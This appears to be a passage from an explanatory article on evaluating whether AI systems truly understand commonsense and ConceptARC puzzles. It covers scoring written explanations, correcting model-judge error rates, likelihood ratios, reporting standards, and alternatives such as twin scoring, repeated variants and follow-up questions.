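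| Solver | Right grid | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

#### Text made the models look better

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

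The text format made some of these coincidences possible because it represents each colour as an arbitrary number from 0 to 9. This gives the colours an order they don't have in a picture. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was instead to list the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest. This produced the right grid, but it could fail if someone renumbered the colours.

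Beger and colleagues also replaced the numbers with symbols such as "&" and "@" when testing a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the better-known test that ConceptARC resembles. The model's accuracy fell from an average of 79% over two runs to 65%. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so the model had probably been getting some help from the numbers or from having seen the usual format in training, though symbols may also be harder for a model to process for unrelated reasons.

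The comparison with people is less certain than it looks, because nearly a fifth of the rules that people gave with right grids were unclear or missing. If a marker marked all of these wrong, people's joint score would be 0.73 × 0.74 = 54%, slightly below o3's 55%. If all of these people had in fact found the intended rule, it would be 68%. Most of them probably understood the puzzle and didn't bother to describe the rule properly, but a benchmark that requires explanations needs a policy for such cases in advance. The people also saw pictures rather than rows of numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given numbers would use the same shortcuts.

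#### Images made them look worse

The researchers' figures are detailed enough to calculate all three scores for the models:

| Model and format | Right grid | Intended rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 43.8% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 4.0% |
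| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 4.6% |

When the models saw pictures instead of numbers, all three gave the intended rule more often than the right grid. Gemini's accuracy was only 5.8%, but it described the intended rule for nearly a quarter of the puzzles. In 77% of the cases that the researchers could assess, it made a visual error such as miscounting the rows or putting an object slightly out of place. The joint score of 4.6% understates how often Gemini recognised the concept even more than accuracy does, because it counts every drawing error as a failure of understanding.

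With text, o3 beat Claude by 20 points on accuracy, but the two models gave the intended rule equally often. Claude was apparently as good as o3 at finding the rule but worse at applying it or presenting the result. Presentation mattered most when Claude worked without Python. Its accuracy was then 60.2%, but would have been 72.5% if the researchers had accepted grids with harmless formatting differences, such as brackets around the rows.

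In text, the rule matched the grid the model produced in 92% to 98% of cases. This is a stricter check than most commonsense items allow, because a rule can determine the colour of every cell, while an explanation such as "a thing has to be smaller than the space it goes into" only has to match a one-word answer. A match still doesn't prove the model used the rule.

The overall rates are also more reliable than the result for any one puzzle. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, these rates hardly changed, but the rule fell into the same group all three times for only 54% to 56% of the grids.

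These percentages don't carry over to commonsense questions. A marker can check a ConceptARC rule against the examples it has to fit, but can check an explanation of the trophy item only against their own knowledge. Everyday questions also have no colour codes to exploit, though they have other shortcuts, and a system can fail the questions for reasons unrelated to common sense. A designer therefore has as much reason to look at both kinds of mark.

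### Whether an unexpected reason should fail

Beger and colleagues describe the unintended rules as different from the ones the puzzles were meant to elicit, but not wrong. Whether a system should lose a mark for such a rule depends on what the score is for.

Millière and Rathkopf argue against failing a system just because it works differently from people, a mistake they call "mechanistic chauvinism". If a model adds numbers by a method that no human uses, but the method works for any numbers, the model can add. A model that has only memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it will fail on a sum that isn't in the table. On this view, the test of a strange rule is whether it works on new cases.

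The ConceptARC results offer some evidence on this, because each rule had to work on a new grid as well as on the examples. When o3 wrote an intended rule for a text puzzle, its grid was right 264 times out of 275 (96%), compared with 76 out of 137 (55%) when it wrote an unintended one. Gemini's figures were 95% and 54%. Some of this difference may arise because hard puzzles lead to both strange rules and wrong grids. Still, a rule that fits all the examples but fails nearly half the time on the next grid deserves a lower mark than one that almost always works.

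But the unintended rules vary in how close they come to the intended concept. In a puzzle about telling the inside of a shape from the outside, Gemini's rule was to change a magenta cell to black if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. This is a sensible way to define "outside". As worded, the rule would miss the middle cell of a solid three-by-three magenta block, which touches only other magenta cells, but that is a fault in the details. Gemini's idea of sorting shapes by colour number could not be fixed by rewording, because it has nothing to do with top and bottom.

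For commonsense items, a marker can try to think of a new question where the unexpected reason and the expected one would lead to different answers. "If the suitcase were too big, the trophy would go in easily" should pass, because the same reasoning works for any object and container. "People usually repair roofs, not trees" leads to the right answer about the tree that crashed through a roof, but would lead to the wrong one in a story about an orchard after a storm. Although true, this explanation should fail if the claim is about general knowledge, but it might pass if the claim is only that the system can justify its answer to a reader.

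The designer could add a third mark for "valid but unlikely to generalise" and publish two joint scores, one counting those explanations as acceptable and one counting them as unacceptable. If the scores are 63% and 60%, the argument over how to count them hardly matters.

### Correcting a score for marking errors

Because of false passes and false fails, the share of explanations that markers pass usually differs from the share that are good. If the designer knows how often each mistake happens, they can correct the measured share with simple algebra.

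Let *t* be the true share of good explanations, *f* the false-pass rate (the share of bad explanations that pass) and *g* the false-fail rate (the share of good explanations that fail). Good explanations pass at a rate of 1 − *g* and bad ones at a rate of *f*, so

observed share = *t* × (1 − *g*) + (1 − *t*) × *f*

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (observed share − *f*) ÷ (1 − *g* − *f*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the formula comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from imperfect screening test results.

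The judge in HumorBench, the test about cartoon captions, had a false-pass rate of 14.8% and a false-fail rate of 6.5%. If a judge with these rates passes 30% of a system's explanations, the corrected share is (0.30 − 0.148) ÷ 0.787 = 19%. If it passes 80%, the corrected share is (0.80 − 0.148) ÷ 0.787 = 83%.

The correction lowers one score and raises the other because the judge can falsely pass only bad explanations and falsely fail only good ones, so the balance of mistakes depends on how many explanations are good. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when about 69% are good. The judge also makes systems look more alike than they are, since an observed gap of 50 points between two systems becomes about 64 after correction.

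To correct a joint score, the designer should apply the formula only to explanations that came with right answers, and measure the error rates on those explanations too, because judges may be more lenient when the answer is right. In the 100-item table, markers passed 60 of the 85 explanations that came with right answers, or 71%. At that pass rate, errors at HumorBench's rates would nearly cancel, so the corrected joint score would still be about 60%.

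#### How uncertain the corrected score is

The error rates are estimates from a check set, a sample of explanations that both people and the judge have marked. HumorBench's check set had 300 explanations, of which only about 54 were bad. If a judge with these error rates marks 500 explanations from a new system, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 28% for the corrected score of 19%, and about 76% to 89% for the corrected score of 83%. The low score is less certain because it depends mostly on the false-pass rate, which is estimated from the 54 or so bad explanations.

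Lee and colleagues show how to choose a better mix of good and bad explanations for the check set. With a judge like this one, a designer who expects an observed score of about 30% should include roughly seven bad explanations for every two good ones. If the expected score is 80%, the set should have about five good explanations for every two bad ones.

Another option is to skip the judge. If people marked 300 of the new system's own explanations and found that 19% were good, the interval would be about 15% to 24%, much narrower than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for seven model judges on pairs of chatbot replies, and human marking alone was more precise every time. On another set of replies, a corrected judge did better. A judge is therefore most useful when one check set can serve many systems, which works only if the judge's error rates are the same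 for all of them.

#### When the correction makes things worse

A judge's error rates can vary a lot between the systems it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two judges to compare two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference by a wide margin.

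The correction failed because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The formula divides by 1 − *g* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to quality. This value was 0.787 for HumorBench's judge. For Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

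Another method, which used hand-marked answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its 14.9-point lead was about three times too large. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most pleasing result.

Even a modest difference in a judge's error rates on two models can hide a gap of several points between their scores. HumorBench's judge made fewer mistakes on Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. If that difference is real and the judge passed half of each model's explanations, the corrected scores would be 48% for Gemini and 42% for Claude.

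Researchers don't always have enough hand-marked examples to check this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 hand-marked pairs of comments to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes constant error rates, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### How much one passed item shows

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing a single test doesn't establish that a system has a capacity, and that failing one doesn't prove that the system lacks it. A single item can still provide weak or strong evidence. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence by dividing the probability of the result under one hypothesis by its probability under the other.

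Suppose a system either has the relevant everyday knowledge or relies on a shortcut. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Knowing system | Shortcut system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 95% | 90% |
| Explains well | 90% | 30% |

The likelihood ratio for a right answer alone is 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06. A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence, so a right answer gives the designer almost no evidence about which kind of system produced it.

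Now suppose that the explanation also passes, and that the marker has HumorBench's error rates. An explanation can pass because it is good and the marker recognises this, or because it is bad and the marker misses it:

- For the knowing system, the probability is 0.90 × 0.935 + 0.10 × 0.148 = 0.856.
- For the shortcut system, the probability is 0.30 × 0.935 + 0.70 × 0.148 = 0.384.

The ratio for a right answer with a passed explanation is (0.95 × 0.856) ÷ (0.90 × 0.384) = 2.35. If the marker's false-pass rate rises to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.36, because the shortcut system's bad explanations then usually pass too. The last column shows what someone should believe after seeing the result if they first thought the two kinds of system were equally likely.

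| Result on one item | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is the knowing one |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.06 | 51% |
| Right answer, explanation passed, 14.8% false passes | 2.35 | 70% |
| Right answer, explanation passed, 60% false passes | 1.36 | 58% |

A failed explanation can be more informative than a passed one. With the more accurate marker, the shortcut system is about four times as likely as the knowing one to produce a right answer with a failed explanation. A designer who reports only the passes would discard this evidence.

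#### What the calculation assumes

The most important input is the assumption that the shortcut system explains its answers well 30% of the time. A fluent model might choose its answers by a shortcut and still write good explanations, like the program that always picks the first noun and has a separate component for writing reasons. If the shortcut system explains well 85% of the time, the ratio with the more accurate marker falls from 2.35 to 1.11. Better marking would hardly help, because the explanations really are good. For current models, 85% may well be closer to the truth than 30%, which would make a passed explanation weak evidence of how the system chose its answer.

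Multiplying the probabilities for the answer and the explanation also assumes that the two are independent for each kind of system. They usually aren't. In ConceptARC, for example, o3 got far more grids right when it had written an intended rule. But the assumption matters little here, because the ratio would still be 2.30 if every good explanation came with a right answer for both kinds of system.

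It matters more if the marker's errors depend on the system or on the answer. A shortcut system might write in a smooth style that the marker favors, or the marker might be less strict after seeing a right answer. A false-pass rate measured on other explanations would then be too low, and the true ratio could be closer to 1.36 than to 2.35.

The most troublesome assumption is that items are independent. If they were, ten passes would raise the ratio to more than 5,000, which would be very strong evidence that the system has the knowledge being tested. But suppose the shortcut system uses one template for all its explanations, and the marker either always accepts it or never does. If the probability that the marker accepts it is 0.384, as for a single item, the ratio after ten passes is just under 1, because the knowing system would occasionally fail an item by bad luck, while an accepted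 template would pass every time. Real tests probably lie between these extremes, so 60 similar items can provide much less evidence than 60 varied ones.

Finally, a real system may know about containers but rely on shortcuts for questions about people's motives. The calculation treats it as doing one or the other on every question. Scoring each kind of question separately would help, as long as each kind has enough items.

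### What a report of results should disclose

Most benchmark papers leave out some of what a reader needs for these calculations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also recommends measuring the parts of a complex ability separately, which for this kind of test means reporting answers and explanations separately.

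Government bodies have begun to publish advice too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request from the US standards agency for comments on draft guidance, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends checking automatic marks against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automating the marking can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. Answer-only commonsense tests are an example of this.

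*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks for confidence intervals on almost every result. A system that gets 83 of 100 questions right might have scored anywhere from 74% to 89% on a different set of similar questions. ISED adds that if two systems' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think that one is better. But when both systems take the same test, there can be evidence that one is better even if their intervals overlap. If one system gets 83 questions right and another gets the same 83 plus seven more, their intervals overlap, yet chance alone would give all seven to the same system only about once in 64 times. Designers should therefore compare systems question by question.

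The designer also has to weigh ISED's advice against the risk that developers will train on whatever is published. ISED suggests holding back part of the test and sharing sensitive details only with trusted organisations. A designer who keeps the detailed marking guidelines private can still publish the criteria with a few marked examples.

Within those limits, a report on a benchmark that requires explanations should disclose:

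- The claim that the score is meant to support, and which of the three scores supports it.
- Where the items came from, how many there are of each kind, and how many the designer has kept private.
- The exact version and settings of each system, the full instructions, and whether the answer or the explanation came first.
- All four combinations of right and wrong answers with good and poor reasons, for each system.
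- The marking criteria, including what markers did with missing or unclear explanations and with valid reasons that nobody expected.
- Who the markers were, how many marked each explanation, whether they knew which system wrote it, and how often they agreed before adjudication.
- For a model judge, its exact version and instructions, the size of the check set, and its false-pass and false-fail rates for each system and for people.
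- The raw score and any corrected score, with confidence intervals and a note on whether they allow for uncertainty about the error rates as well as the choice of items.
- The human score under the same rules, and how the designer recruited the people.
- Any financial or working relationship between the people who ran the test and the developers of the systems.

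## Getting stronger evidence without marking explanations

A designer who worries mainly about shortcuts may not need explanations. The designer can instead keep the answer key, ask several related questions, and give credit only for a pattern of answers that a shortcut is unlikely to produce. In most versions of this approach, a program can still do all the marking.

### Scoring twins together

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed including both halves of every Winograd schema and giving a point only when a system gets both right. A program that always picks the noun mentioned first then scores 0% instead of 50%, and the expected score for random guessing falls from 50% to 25% (½ × ½).

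They tried this on RoBERTa after training it on Winogrande. The model is long obsolete, but the results show how the method works.

| Test | Sentences marked singly | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Winograd schemas | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| The same, without sentences that word association solves | 89.5% | 79.1% |
| Winogrande | 71.5% | 58.5% |

Random mistakes alone would produce about the same ten-point drop on the standard schemas, so the drop is weaker evidence against RoBERTa than it looks. A system that got 89.7% of sentences right and made its mistakes at random would get both halves right 0.897² = 80.5% of the time, which is close to RoBERTa's score.

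The pattern of mistakes is more informative. The two scores imply that RoBERTa got both halves right in 108 of the 136 pairs and only one half right in the other 28. Getting only one half right means choosing the same noun both times, so RoBERTa failed to respond to the special word in all 28 pairs.

Elazar and colleagues also tested models that hadn't trained on schemas. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and had the model choose between the two special words, as in "the trophy is too large" or "the trophy is too small". The smaller version of BERT got 53% of the Winogrande sentences right but only 11% of the pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, although the researchers call BERT's performance random. Together, the two scores imply that BERT chose the same word for both nouns in 84% of pairs.

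Twin scoring misses any shortcut that works on both halves. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the two nouns, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", RoBERTa still got both halves right in 40% of the standard pairs, including the trophy item. They suspect that RoBERTa had memorised that item because it is so well known. An explanation might not expose memorisation, because a model could have memorised the explanation from the same web pages. It would be more likely to expose a word association, for instance if the system wrote that people repair roofs and remove trees.

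### Repeating and varying the question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions every time. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on repeated attempts.

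The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%. All five scored 100% on a measure that allows failed attempts, so they could apparently do the tasks, but not reliably.

If the strict measure uses four attempts at each variant, as its name ("family pass⁴") suggests, passing a family takes 16 right answers. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would pass about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, which would then mean the mistakes cluster in a few families that a designer could inspect.

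The 85.8% doesn't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. It is also weak evidence about common sense. Only four of the 136 families test everyday physical knowledge, and two more test cause and effect. More than half of the questions include a picture, and visual mistakes caused 73% of the wrong answers. If a model miscounts the mugs, checking its answer against the key can't show whether it overlooked one or misunderstood which mugs were at the front, but an explanation listing the mugs it counted might.

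Repeats alone don't rule out shortcuts. The first-noun program gives the same answer every time, so it can pass any number of repeats. A variant exposes it only if the right answer changes position. The designer therefore has to suspect a shortcut before writing a variant that exposes it, but occasionally finds an unsuspected one in an explanation.

People don't always repeat their answers either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment in which 70 people answered everyday questions, such as where Chicago is if Ali is facing it and then turns right. When people retried the questions they had got wrong, their new answers were only moderately consistent with their first ones, so some of the original mistakes were probably slips. The experiment didn't repeat the questions people had got right, so it can't provide a human score for a test that requires the right answer every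 time.

### Ten new cases for each rule

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to ConceptARC's coloured-grid puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles and used it to build ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 puzzles. Each has three worked examples and ten test grids, all following the same rule.

The best model the researchers tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. They tested only models anyone can download, so the strongest models might do much better.

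If Qwen's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of the puzzles. It had therefore probably found a reliable rule for some puzzles and, for many others, a rule that worked only some of the time. The earlier ConceptARC study found coincidental rules like these by reading models' explanations. But a rule that works on half of all new grids has about a one in 1,000 chance of working on ten in a row, so testing ten grids can rule it out without anyone reading an explanation.

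The standard is also strict. A model must get every cell right in all ten grids, so one that understood the rule perfectly but made a single mistake would fail the puzzle. A written rule would distinguish that model from one that never understood. Some puzzles may also be faulty, although Mondorf and colleagues reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected problems in 6.2%. For 68.9% of the puzzles, at least one of the models solved each of the ten grids, which is good evidence that those puzzles are solvable. For the rest, readers have to rely on the manual review.

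A system with no common sense can also be consistent. The researchers trained a tiny network called VARC on the worked examples alone. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58.3%, far more than Qwen. VARC was not trained on any text and can't explain anything. Passing ten cases shows that a system has learned something that works for those cases, but it may not be able to use it elsewhere.

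Someone could generate commonsense items in the same way, with a template such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and a list of other objects and containers. Ten cases would take almost no effort to write. But a system could pass them all by choosing the first noun when the sentence ends in "big" and the second when it ends in "small". The generator would also need to produce sentences like "The suitcase can't hold the trophy because it's too small", where that rule gives the wrong answer.

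### Separating knowledge from reasoning

A system can get a question wrong because it lacks a fact or because it fails to put the facts together. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Simplicity*, try to separate these causes with ReComSBench, a method for sorting the questions in an existing benchmark. It has three steps:

1. A language model reasons through each question several times, and a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer.
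2. The model lists the facts used in each of these attempts, and the program picks the attempt with the fewest.
3. The program removes any facts that the question already contains. The number left over is the question's reasoning difficulty.

CommonsenseQA includes a question about where all animals live, and the right answer is the surface of the earth. A system that has learned that animals need air and water still has to infer that they can't live on the moon and that only some of them can live in a meadow or a zoo.

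Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, scored 84.1% on the easiest third of CommonsenseQA by this measure and 59.3% on the hardest third. A single overall score would not show this gap of 24.8 percentage points. Llama 3.1 also produced the difficulty ratings, so the gap might partly reflect its quirks. But Gemma 2, a small 2024 model from another company, had a gap of 19.6 points on the same questions.

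The sorting shows where a system struggles, but a shortcut could still produce the right answers in any group. The number of facts is also a rough measure, because a wordy model will list more of them. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the process is partly random and say it suits comparisons across many questions.

To test knowledge separately, they give the model the facts on the list and ask the question again. If the score rises, the model may have been failing to produce those facts itself. But one fact in their example is that the earth's surface "satisfies universal habitat conditions", which practically gives away the answer. The score could rise for that reason alone, as it did with the CoS-E explanations that leaked the answer.

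Another of their measures is the share of the listed facts that appear in the model's own reasoning. This is a way of marking explanations against a reference, and it has the usual weakness of giving a low mark to a sound argument that uses different facts.

### Asking follow-up questions

Davis couldn't think of a good follow-up question about the sack of potatoes, but the trophy item has several with definite answers:

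- Would a bigger suitcase solve the problem? (Yes.)
- Would a bigger trophy solve it? (No.)
- If the trophy and the suitcase were both twice as big, would the trophy fit? (No.)

A system that guessed would get all three right one time in eight. The questions test much of what a good explanation would contain, and a system can't pass them by repeating its first answer in other words. They can give hints, though, since the first suggests that the suitcase's size matters. It is safer to ask each in a separate conversation, after the system has committed to an answer. Their main limitation is that they test only the consequences the designer thought of.

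A live examiner can choose each question based on the last answer. If a system says that the trophy doesn't fit because it is too heavy, the examiner can ask whether a lighter trophy of the same size would fit. This should reveal specific misunderstandings better than a fixed list of questions, and it is harder to prepare for.

*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 students in a programming course about their code in 546 sittings. The model cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average, or about $750 in total. Human examiners would have spent about 146 hours on the same work, or roughly 16 minutes per sitting. The staff still needed two to three hours per exercise to review the topics, and a teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running the system over the semester.

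No human checked a grade before the system recorded it, but students could appeal. They filed 23 appeals, 13 of which came from one recurring error. Appeals are unlikely to reveal marks that are too generous, because students rarely have a reason to contest them. A language model taking a benchmark can't be expected to appeal, so the designer would have to check a sample of transcripts for marks that are too high or too low.

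Human examiners can be inconsistent, so they aren't an obvious standard to check against. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of a British medical exam in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In another study it cites, 28 people graded programming work with a shared marking guide and hardly agreed. Live probing therefore has the same marking problems as written explanations. Each system also gets different questions, which makes scores harder to compare, so live probing seems better for investigating one system than for ranking several.

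### Mixing in ordinary sentences

Davis thought it might be worthwhile to change the test questions by mixing schema halves with roughly the same number of difficult pronouns from ordinary text. A trick that works on only one kind of question would get at most 100% on that kind and about 50% on the other, or about 75% overall. He therefore proposed a pass mark of about 85%.

On a 60-question test, a system that was perfect on the schemas and guessed on the ordinary sentences would reach the 85% pass mark about 2% of the time. But a system could pass with 100% on the schemas and only 70% on the ordinary sentences. Setting a separate pass mark for each half would be stricter and just as easy.

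Ordinary sentences are easier to collect than schemas, and they can test knowledge that schemas seldom test. Kocijan and colleagues quote a children's book in which Mama sits down beside Sarah: "Gently she stroked her hair and let the child weep." Working out who "she" is takes some knowledge of how parents comfort children. It would be hard to make "she" refer to Sarah by changing only a word or two, so this sentence has no twin. Without a twin, they point out, nobody can be sure that a system used common sense rather than a clue in the sentence's structure. Sentences from well-known books may also be in a model's training data.

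The proposal guards against tricks that work only on schemas, but the systems that beat the challenge were language models trained on huge amounts of ordinary text. Word associations from that text could help with both halves of the test, so mixing the sentences would probably have done little to stop those systems. Their answers alone also wouldn't have shown why they passed.

### Choosing between these methods and explanations

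| Method | Extra work | How it is marked | What a failure can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins scored together | A second version of each question | Answer key | That the system ignored the changed word |
| Repeats and variants | More answers, and new versions of each question | Answer key | Whether a mistake is occasional or persistent |
| Sorting by reasoning difficulty | A model to rate the questions | Answer key, with ratings that depend on the model | Which kinds of question are hard |
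| Fixed follow-ups | A few short questions per item | Answer key | Which consequence the system got wrong |
| Live probing | An examiner, and checks on the examiner | Judgement | Often the specific misunderstanding |
| Ordinary sentences mixed in | Finding and checking the sentences | Answer key | That success depends on one format |
| Written explanations | Marking criteria, and a mark for each explanation | Judgement | Often the specific mistake, if the explanation is faithful |

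Methods with an answer key are usually the better choice for catching a known shortcut, and their advantage grows as models become more fluent. The first-noun program fails every pair of twins, however well its separate component writes explanations.

Explanations are worth adding when the answer key shows that something is wrong but not what. With RoBERTa's results on the standard schemas, someone could read explanations for just the 28 pairs with a mistake. At a minute each, those 56 explanations would take about an hour, compared with four and a half hours for all 272. They would help diagnose the failures, but an estimate of the system's overall explanation score based on them would be too low, so the designer would need a random sample for that.

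A sample is also useful when a system passes everything, because the remaining shortcuts are the ones that nobody designed a variant to catch.

The designer can also require one explanation that covers both halves of a twin pair, such as "a thing has to be smaller than the space it goes into". This halves the number of explanations to mark. It also makes circular ones easier to spot, because "the trophy is too big" doesn't explain why the suitcase is the answer when "big" is changed to "small".
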